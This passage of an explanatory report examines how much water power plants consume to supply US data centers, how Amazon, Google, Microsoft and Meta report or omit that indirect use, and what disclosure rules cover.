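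Xiao and colleagues recommend Texas, Montana, Nebraska and South Dakota for data centers because they have plenty of wind or sun and less water scarcity than most of the West. Texas alone would have to supply another 74 to 178 billion kWh a year. Its total renewable generation is 139 billion kWh, and its grid already has congested transmission lines. Xiao and colleagues call their best case extremely challenging. Their grid projections also assume federal support under the Inflation Reduction Act, but Circle of Blue's *Data Center Energy Demand Is Putting Pressure on U.S. Water Supplies* reports that policy changes since then have set back wind and solar.

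### What developers are building and keeping open

Newer power-sector models differ on whether gas or solar will meet most of the added demand. In EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), gas dominates new supply under reference policies, while commitments to carbon-free energy shift investment towards low-emission plants and storage. *Data Center Power Play* (2026), by the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, likewise finds that current policies increase reliance on fossil fuels and that stronger ones would let clean energy supply data centers. Solar fares better in Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026), where higher data center demand more than doubles solar additions in one scenario for the early 2030s. In another scenario, where conditions favour fossil fuels, the higher demand leads mostly to more gas.

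COMPASS's *Water Use Requirements for Data Centers in Texas*, from a University of Texas research consortium, cites a forecast that the state's data centers will pass 70 gigawatts of capacity by 2030. If they all ran constantly on combined-cycle gas with cooling towers, the power plants would consume about 130 billion gallons of water a year. Meeting the same demand with wind and solar would take about 8 billion gallons. Texas coal, gas and nuclear plants now consume roughly 100 billion gallons a year for all customers, according to Axios' *Texas power plants use more water than data centers* (2026). The 130 billion is an upper limit, since developers rarely build everything they plan and data centers seldom run at full capacity.

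COMPASS estimates that Texas data centers used 25 billion gallons in 2025, directly and indirectly, or 0.4% of the state's water. Axios reports that the university's researchers expect that share to reach 3–9% by 2040.

Coal's outlook has changed more than any other power source's. Circle of Blue reports that coal power has fallen by more than half in a decade, to 15% of US electricity. As You Sow (2025), a shareholder advocacy group, says data center demand is now extending the life of some coal plants. WaterTech Online lists delayed coal retirements and recommissioned nuclear plants among the reasons for Bluefield's forecast of rising indirect water use. If a 1,000-megawatt coal plant stayed open and ran at 60% of capacity, it would consume about 6 million cubic metres more water a year than combined-cycle gas plants generating the same electricity. That extra water is 18 times what the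 hypothetical data center uses on site.

Energy storage is growing too. Michigan regulators approved contracts for nearly 1.4 gigawatts of storage to help supply an Oracle data center, according to S&P Global. Batteries consume no water, but they return less electricity than they take in, so their effect on water use depends on how that electricity was generated. A battery that returns 85% of the electricity it takes in raises the water intensity of combined-cycle gas from 0.8 to 0.94 litres per kWh. The same battery adds almost no water use if it stores solar power that would otherwise have gone unused.

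New supply will probably consume less water per kilowatt-hour than existing plants do, while total consumption rises. If the added electricity were 60% combined-cycle gas, 20% wind and solar, 10% coal and 10% nuclear, generating it would consume 0.94 litres of water per kWh, with coal and nuclear plants accounting for almost half of that. Guidi and Dominici's average for large data centers, without hydropower, is 1.11 litres per kWh. But Smith and colleagues expect data centers to use more than three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2024. To keep indirect water use at its 2024 level, the average would have to drop to about 0.33 litres per kWh, which seems very unlikely by 2030 with gas as the main new source.

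### Generating power on site

Many developers no longer plan to rely on the grid. The research firm Cleanview found that a third of planned data centers would generate electricity "behind the meter", on the customer's side of the utility connection, and that most of these would burn gas (E&E News, *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*).

Several of the best-known projects use turbines. Data Center Dynamics' *Natural gas plant planned for Stargate AI data center campus* reported an application for ten simple-cycle turbines at the first site of Stargate, the joint venture between OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and MGX. E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines* reported that Mississippi regulators have issued an air permit for on-site generation at a data center owned by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Amazon has acquired an off-grid plant in Texas that will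 use only simple-cycle turbines, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *The Real Reason Data Center Gas Power Plants Are So Dirty*.

A permit doesn't show how much a turbine will run. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build* reports that the permits for Stargate's turbines allow continuous use, although the site's developer, Crusoe, says the turbines are only for backup. If Crusoe is right, the grid will supply nearly all of the site's electricity, and its indirect water use will depend on the power plants supplying that grid. At least 38 Texas data centers have received similar permits for on-site power since 2024.

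Alston and colleagues' figure of zero for simple turbines leaves out the water that some operators inject to reduce pollution. A turbine with an efficiency of 35% burns about 0.2 kilograms of gas per kilowatt-hour, so injecting an equal weight of water would consume about 0.2 litres. That would still be much less than a combined-cycle plant with a cooling tower consumes.

An on-site combined-cycle plant with a cooling tower would be worse for the host town's water supply than the same plant elsewhere. At the hypothetical data center, it would add 0.92 litres per kWh of IT electricity to the 0.4 that the site already consumes, more than tripling the site's demand on local water. Total consumption would be the same as with a distant plant, but the plant's water would normally count as direct use because it is consumed on the property. A company could also report no indirect use for such a site,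 since it buys no electricity.

### Low carbon or low water

Power supplies rank differently by carbon emissions than by water use. Burning gas releases 0.18 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kWh of heat, and burning coal releases 0.32, based on figures in *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers*. Dividing these amounts by the plant efficiencies used earlier gives the emissions in the table.

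| Power supply | Water (litres per kWh) | Carbon dioxide at the plant (kg per kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, tower | 2.5 | 0 |
| Coal, tower | 2.0 | 0.84 |
| Combined-cycle gas, tower | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| Combined-cycle gas, dry cooling | 0.01 | about 0.33 |
| Simple gas turbine | 0 | 0.52 |
| Wind and solar | about 0.05 | 0 |

The gas figures leave out methane that escapes before the gas is burned. At the 2.3% leakage rate quoted in the same paper, this methane would add roughly a quarter to the warming effect over 100 years.

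Amazon's Texas plant illustrates the trade-off between emissions and water use. Its permit allows up to 33 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, enough for simple turbines to generate about 60 billion kWh. Combined-cycle plants with cooling towers could generate the same electricity with about 21 million tons, but they would consume about 13 billion gallons of water. With dry cooling, they would emit only slightly more and consume less than 0.2 billion gallons. Gas developers can therefore avoid most of the trade-off by paying for the more complex plant and its air-cooled condenser. The Environmental Integrity Project's *The Power Behind AI* (2026) calls for both combined-cycle turbines and technology that minimizes water use, which in practice points to dry cooling. The group's first preference is solar and wind with batteries.

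Nuclear power involves a harder trade-off, because dry cooling reduces a nuclear plant's output by much more. Replacing combined-cycle gas that has cooling towers with nuclear power consumes about 5 extra cubic metres of water (1,400 gallons) for each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided. Replacing coal with nuclear power consumes only about 0.6 extra cubic metres per tonne. Five cubic metres matters little beside a large lake, and a coastal plant can cool with seawater. It matters much more in a desert basin, unless the plant can use treated wastewater that no one else needs.

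## What companies and governments report and leave out

To estimate how much water is used to generate a data center's electricity, an analyst needs to know how much electricity the site uses and which plants supply it. Operators rarely publish both. Of the largest American operators, only Meta publishes an estimate of its indirect water use. Most disclosure rules cover only the water used on the data center's property.

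### What the four largest operators publish

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta account for about two thirds of the combined power capacity of the 15 large data center companies in a ranking cited by Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026). Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher at VU Amsterdam, reviewed the four companies' latest reports and ranked Meta first for transparency, Google and Microsoft roughly tied for second, and Amazon last.

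| Company | On-site water in 2024 (litres per kWh) | Other data | Indirect use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.15 | Company water total, but no electricity use | Not published |
| Meta | 0.19 | Electricity and water withdrawal for each large site | Published |
| Microsoft | 0.30 | Water and power metrics for individual sites, new in 2026 | Not published |
| Google | 1.15 | Water for each site | Not published |

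The rates in the table come from Amazon's published comparison, as reported in TechRadar's *Amazon reveals exactly how much water its data centers used last year*. Google's figure reportedly covers only the data centers that run its Gemini AI models (ETV Bharat, *Amazon Discloses 9 Billion Litres Of Data Centre Water Use In 2025*, 2026). This makes little difference, because the rate for all of Google's data centers is still more than three times Microsoft's. The Southern Alliance figures put it at 0.94 litres per kWh of total electricity, or about 1.03 per kWh of IT electricity at a PUE of 1.10.

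Amazon first disclosed its data centers' total water use in June 2026. They used 2.5 billion gallons (9.5 billion litres) in 2025, or 0.12 litres per kWh, excluding sites that partners run. Amazon doesn't publish its electricity use, but dividing the total by the rate gives about 79 billion kWh of IT electricity, if both figures cover the same sites. The ratio of indirect to direct water use can be estimated without that electricity total. Assuming a PUE of 1.15, Amazon's indirect use would be about 11 times its direct use at 1.11 litres per kWh, the US average without reservoirs, and 43 times at the Berkeley laboratory's 4.52. Because Amazon has the lowest on-site rate of the companies, it leaves out the largest share of its water use.

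Google consumed 10.9 billion gallons of water in 2025, 34% more than the year before, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). It doesn't publish a companywide rate, arguing that a global average would hide how it chooses cooling systems according to local water risk. Consumption does vary widely between its sites. Civil Beat's *Data Centers Consume Massive Amounts Of Water* reports that in 2024 Google's data center in Council Bluffs, Iowa, consumed 1 billion gallons, while an air-cooled one in Pflugerville, Texas, consumed 10,000, about as much as one Texas home uses in two months.

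The Pflugerville figure also illustrates what on-site reporting misses. Google does not publish the site's electricity use, but even a small data center drawing a steady 10 megawatts would use 88 million kWh a year. At 1.11 litres per kWh, power plants would consume about 26 million gallons to supply it, some 2,600 times as much as the site consumed.

De Vries-Gao estimated Google's indirect water use at about three times its direct use in a paper published in 2026, according to *AI Data Centers Use Far More Water Than Most Tech Giants Report*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. Google's direct use is 0.94 litres per kWh, so a ratio of three implies that generating its electricity consumes about 2.8 litres per kWh. That is between the US averages of 1.11 without reservoirs and 4.52 with them, which would give ratios of 1.2 and 4.8. Google's indirect use is probably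 larger than its direct use, but by a much smaller factor than Meta's, because Google evaporates far more water on site.

### Meta's indirect figure

Meta's *2025 Environmental Data Index* (2025) reports that generating the company's electricity in 2024 consumed 72.2 billion litres (19 billion gallons) of water. Its data centers and offices consumed 3.1 billion litres directly, so indirect use was 23 times as large. The total, 19.9 billion gallons, is a little less than the 21 billion that Woody and Chediak reported.

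The gap between Meta's indirect and direct water use widened in 2025. TechRadar's *Meta admits its 2030 net-zero target may not survive the AI boom* gives 26.1 billion gallons of indirect use and 790 million of direct use, a ratio of 33 to 1. Harder (2026), in *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%*, reports that electricity use rose by 35% and indirect water use by 37%, while direct consumption fell by 4%. But direct consumption rose by 24% in regions of high water stress, which now account for 31% of the direct total.

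Meta's figures for the water used to generate its electricity work out to 3.4 litres per kWh in 2021, 3.9 in 2024 and 4.0 in 2025. In the Macknick review, median water consumption for coal, gas and nuclear plants without carbon capture is about 3.1 litres per kWh or less, so Meta's estimate almost certainly includes evaporation from reservoirs. The Meta site that used the most electricity in 2024 was in Prineville, Oregon, a state with many dams. Meta's notes on methods explain how it calculates on-site withdrawal and consumption, but not how it calculates the water used to generate its electricity.

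At 1.11 litres per kWh, Meta's indirect water use in 2025 would be about 27.5 billion litres, and the ratio of indirect to direct use would drop from 33 to 9. This adjustment is rough because 1.11 is a US average and about a ninth of Meta's electricity in 2024 went to data centers in Ireland, Denmark and Sweden, but indirect use would still be far larger than direct use.

Other entries in the index also appear inconsistent. Meta defines WUE as withdrawal divided by IT electricity and publishes a value of 0.19, but its total data center withdrawal, electricity and PUE give 0.25. The published value may leave out leased buildings or some uses of water. For 2021, the index lists 162 million litres of consumption by data centers and 2,406 million by offices. It lists the same two figures for water-stressed areas and all other areas, so someone probably copied them into the wrong rows.

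Harder warns that Meta's growing reliance on natural gas could increase its indirect water use. The total could well rise, but the average per kilowatt-hour might fall. The utility Entergy is pursuing more than 5,200 megawatts of new gas units for Meta's data centers in Louisiana. If these are combined-cycle plants with cooling towers and run at 70% of capacity, they will generate about 32 billion kWh a year and consume 6.7 billion gallons of water. Meta used less electricity than that worldwide in 2025 but reported 26.1 billion gallons of indirect water use, about four times as much.

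### Why the others do not report it

Google told Woody and Chediak that it does not report indirect use and has concentrated on buying renewable energy. Microsoft gave no figure and did not say whether it calculates one, but said it focuses on water used directly in the communities where it operates. The most specific reason came from Brandon Oyer, head of energy and water for Amazon Web Services, who said in the Los Angeles Times version of their article that no standard protocol exists. If companies are to report indirect use collectively, he said, "We need industry alignment on one."

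Some independent experts sympathize with the companies. Peter Gleick, a co-founder of the Pacific Institute, told Axios that it is "probably not totally fair" to hold them accountable for water used by power plants, though he considers the question legitimate and thinks it would speed up the move to renewable energy. Kenneth Gillingham, an economist at Yale, points out that the plants can be far from the data center and that their water use matters less where water is plentiful. Josh Parker, Nvidia's head of sustainability, objects that nobody examines the electricity of other industries as closely.

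These arguments are stronger on responsibility than on disclosure. The power company, not the data center operator, chooses how to cool its plants. But operators do choose between cooling systems that use more water and ones that use more electricity, and they advertise the water they save on site. Readers need the indirect figure to judge such claims. They also need it to judge Google's defense of water cooling, which is that it can reduce energy use and carbon emissions compared with air cooling. Lower energy use would also reduce water use at power plants, but Google publishes no estimate of how much. The public can't always get the information from the power company either. Arizona's regulator, for example, doesn't require utilities to report it.

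### What the existing standards settle

Oyer's statement is only partly right, because a method has existed since 2011, when Patterson and colleagues' paper for the Green Grid proposed source WUE alongside the on-site measure. Source WUE equals WUE + PUE × water intensity. The international standard for WUE, ISO/IEC 30134-9, followed in 2022. Its Category 3, the most extensive of three reporting levels, also includes water used to produce the energy. The World Resources Institute's guidance on purchased electricity provides factors that a company can multiply by its own electricity use.

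The value of that factor is the main unsettled question. The 2011 method doesn't resolve how to divide reservoir evaporation among a dam's uses, the example values in the 2022 standard date from 2002, and the institute's factors count turbine flow as withdrawal. None of these sources gives the industry an agreed rule for choosing between the average mix of power plants and the plants that respond to new demand, or for counting renewable contracts. On-site WUE isn't fully uniform either, partly because some companies base it on withdrawal. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* notes that neither protocol distinguishes drinking water from reclaimed wastewater. Seven of the 20 operators in its survey published no WUE.

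Meta used 18.4 billion kWh of electricity in 2024. The table shows how much the water use attributed to that electricity depends on the accounting method.

| Accounting choice | Litres per kWh | Billion litres | Multiple of on-site use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, after counting renewable contracts | 0.28 | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| US average consumption, no reservoirs | 1.11 | 20 | 6.5 |
| Meta, before counting contracts | 3.9 | 72 | 23 |
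| Berkeley laboratory average, with reservoirs | 4.52 | 83 | 27 |
| US average withdrawal | 43.8 | 807 | 143 |

Every row compares consumption figures except the last, which compares withdrawal figures. The highest total is about 160 times the lowest. Amazon could reasonably object if readers compared its figure from the fourth method with a competitor's figure from the first.

The lack of an agreed protocol is a good reason for companies to state their method, but a weak reason to publish nothing. Companies calculated carbon emissions in inconsistent ways for years and still published them. Meta, which is similar in size to Amazon, has figures for indirect water use going back to 2021. Amazon could publish its electricity use by region without settling on a method, and others could then calculate the indirect water use. Kara Hurst, Amazon's chief sustainability officer, told Axios that every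 company building data centers should disclose its environmental footprint and that Amazon would like a single standard.

### Renewable contracts and the zero-water claim

Google, Amazon and Meta buy enough renewable or other low-carbon electricity each year to match their consumption. They do this partly through certificates, each representing one megawatt-hour generated by a wind farm, solar farm or other qualifying plant. Google's argument rests on Townsend's remark that wind, solar and storage projects have practically no water footprint. If those projects supply its data centers, Google has hardly any indirect water use to report.

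Carbon accounting already has two ways of handling electricity contracts. A location-based figure uses the average emissions of the local grid, while a market-based figure uses the electricity the company has contracted to buy. Meta's emissions from purchased energy in 2024 were 5.97 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent by the location-based method and 1,358 tonnes by the market-based method.

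Meta treats water the same way. It reports 72.2 billion litres for its electricity in 2024 but counts only 5.1 billion, because it classes the other 67.1 billion as "avoided" through its contracts. *Meta réévalue son objectif zéro émission nette pour 2030* (Loupia, 2026) gives a total of about 99 billion litres for 2025, of which Meta counts 13.2 billion. Even after these deductions, Meta's indirect use was 1.6 times its direct use in 2024 and more than four times its direct use in 2025.

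The rate after contracts rose from 0.28 to 0.53 litres per kWh. Both figures are well above the rates for wind and solar. Meta's definition of renewable energy includes hydropower, and a small share of it would raise the average that far if Meta counts reservoir evaporation. Nuclear power may explain some of the increase, since TechRadar says the 2025 contracts cover low-carbon as well as renewable electricity.

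Matching a data center's yearly electricity use with contracted generation does not ensure that the contracted plants run when the data center needs power. Suppose a data center uses 1 billion kWh a year, half by day and half by night. Gas plants that consume 0.8 litres of water per kWh increase their output to meet its demand by day, and coal plants that consume 2.0 litres per kWh do so at night. The data center adds 1.4 billion litres of water consumption a year, 0.4 billion at the gas plants and 1.0 billion at the coal plants. Its owner pays for a new solar farm that also generates 1 billion kWh a year, but all by day, so it displaces gas generation and saves only 0.8 billion litres.

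| | Gas plants' basin | Coal plants' basin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added by the data center (billion litres) | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Saved by the solar farm (billion litres) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Net change (billion litres) | −0.4 | +1.0 | +0.6 |

The solar farm's output exactly matches the data center's electricity use, but power plants still consume 0.6 billion litres more water than before. The solar farm doesn't help the people who depend on the coal plants' river, because all the savings are in the other basin. If batteries moved half of the solar output to the night, the plants' net water consumption would fall close to zero in both places. If the solar farm would have existed anyway, the contract saves no water, and the full 1.4 billion litres remain.

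Sixteen state attorneys general argued in a 2025 letter that offsetting electricity from fossil fuels isn't the same as replacing it, Hindustan Times reports. The newspaper adds that abundant water in Michigan can't help if a river in Nevada runs dry. Carbon accounting doesn't have this problem, because a tonne of emissions avoided in one state has the same effect on the climate as a tonne avoided in another.

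How much the objections matter depends on the contract. Meta prefers certificates from the same grid region as the data center, but its rules also allow certificates from the same market or, failing that, the same broad part of the world, such as the Americas. Certificates of that last kind have little effect on the rivers near the data center. Contracts with projects near the site can have a much larger effect. For its data center in Los Lunas, Meta lists 13 new renewable projects in seven New Mexico counties, on the system of the utility that serves the site. When those projects generate electricity, they can reduce the output of gas and coal plants on the same grid.

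Both versions of Meta's figure are therefore useful. The version before contracts is the better starting point for estimating the effect on particular rivers and aquifers, although an average mix cannot identify which power plants respond to the data centers' demand. The version after contracts reflects what the company pays for. "Avoided" is too strong a word for the difference between the two, since Meta's index does not show that the contracts prevented that much water consumption.

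Companies' pledges to replenish water also leave out indirect use. Google's *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* says its projects replenished 7.7 billion gallons in 2025, or 78% of the freshwater it consumed. The pledge covers water that Google consumes "at our sites". If Google's indirect use was three times its direct use, as de Vries-Gao estimated, the projects replenished about 18% of the two combined. Meta restored 6.5 billion litres in 2024, which was twice its direct consumption but less than 9% of its total consumption when the water it reports for electricity generation is included. Amazon and Microsoft also exclude indirect use from their replenishment goals.

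### Water for one AI prompt

Estimates of water use per chatbot question became popular after Li and colleagues estimated in 2023 that GPT-3 consumed 500 millilitres of water for roughly 10 to 50 medium-length responses, depending on where and when it ran. They assumed that each response used about 4 watt-hours of electricity. Each response would then consume 17 millilitres of water, only 2.2 of them at the data center, based on their US averages of 0.55 litres per kilowatt-hour on site and 3.7 at power plants.

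In August 2025, Google published a much lower estimate for its own Gemini app. The median text prompt used 0.24 Wh of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops. The water figure covers only use at the data center. The electricity figure already includes cooling and other overhead, so indirect water is simply the electricity multiplied by the grid's water intensity, with no further adjustment for PUE:

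- At 1.5 litres per kWh, 0.24 Wh × 1.5 = 0.36 millilitres indirect and 0.62 in total.
- At 4.5 litres per kWh, 0.24 Wh × 4.5 = 1.08 millilitres indirect and 1.34 in total.

A litre per kilowatt-hour is the same as a millilitre per watt-hour. Including power plants makes the estimate 2.4 to 5.2 times as large. At 1.11 litres per kWh, the average excluding reservoirs, indirect use would be 0.27 millilitres, almost the same as direct use.

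Google's published figure excludes more than half of the prompt's operating water in both worked cases, but the total is still small. Sending 50 such prompts a day for a year would use 11 to 24 litres. The total per prompt is lower than the 17 millilitres in Li and colleagues mainly because the electricity estimate is about 17 times lower, while the water used per kilowatt-hour is similar.

The comparison is loose because the two estimates cover different models and different kinds of response. A median is also a poor guide to the total, since a few long tasks can use far more electricity than thousands of short questions. Google cautions that the energy per median prompt will change with new models and how people use them. The 2025 figure for one text prompt does not describe the use of an AI agent, which may call a model many times while working for hours on a programming task. The figure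 also omits the water used to train the model and make the chips. A company's annual electricity use is a much better basis for estimating its effect on water supplies.

### What the law requires

No law requires the large US technology companies to report both their direct and their indirect water use, according to Hindustan Times. Masanet cites a count of more than 120 local, state and federal policies on data center water introduced in the United States since January 2025, though policies that are introduced may never be enacted. The rules and proposals in the table all concern on-site water.

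| Rule | Status | Water covered | Power plant water |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 | Adopted in 2024 | Annual water intake and WUE | Not included |
| Minnesota's 2025 data center law | Enacted | Early state review of projects needing over 100 million gallons a year | Not included |
| California bill AB 93 | Vetoed in October 2025 | Estimated use, reported to the water supplier | Not included |
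| Phoenix's rules for large users | In force | Estimated on-site use | Not included |

The European rule is the broadest. It requires operators of data centers whose IT equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts to report every year to a European database. They must report how much water the site takes in, how much of it is drinking water, the resulting WUE, and the site's electricity use. Authorities could use the electricity figures to estimate indirect water use, with a suitable water-use factor for each grid. As adopted, though, the regulation gives the public access only to aggregated data, so outsiders can't use the database to estimate a single site's indirect water use.

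Minnesota's threshold is based on on-site use, so it can miss most of the water a data center consumes. The hypothetical 100-megawatt data center from the first section consumes 93 million gallons a year on site, just below the threshold, while the power plants supplying it consume another 400 million. Switching to dry cooling would put the site further below the threshold but increase the water consumed to generate its electricity.

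A spokesperson for Phoenix's water department told Woody and Chediak that large data center applicants must disclose their estimated on-site water consumption, but that the department does not evaluate indirect use. This is reasonable for a department deciding whether its own pipes and supplies can serve a customer, but a state would also need to count indirect use to know how the same project affects all of its rivers and aquifers. No Arizona agency is required to assess on-site and indirect use together.

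UW–Madison Extension's *Powering Progress or Peril?*, a presentation on research by water policy specialists in Wisconsin, describes fragmented public records in which data centers appear as customers of a water utility instead of as permit holders. No national or regional database covers the industry, so a researcher would have to send separate requests to many utilities. Civil Beat reports that some utilities refused to provide data because of confidentiality. The Wisconsin specialists have proposed model state legislation that includes public disclosure.

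UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on technology companies in July 2026 to publish the "full footprint" of their data centers, including water, but the call has no legal force. Boris Gamazaychikov, co-founder of the research and advisory firm Sustainable AI Group, expects pressure from the companies' corporate customers to achieve more. He told Axios, "I don't think anything regulatory is going to happen soon".

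A disclosure law could cover indirect water use without settling how to count hydropower or renewable contracts. It could require each site to report its monthly electricity use, the grid that supplies it and any power generated on the property, and let whoever does the calculation choose the water factors. Meta's annual figures already allow a rough estimate. Its Los Lunas data center used 1.14 billion kWh in 2024 and withdrew 252 million litres of water. At 1.63 litres per kWh, the average Mokkapati and Das give for the Arizona–New Mexico grid, power plants consumed about 1.9 billion litres to supply the site, more than seven times what it withdrew.
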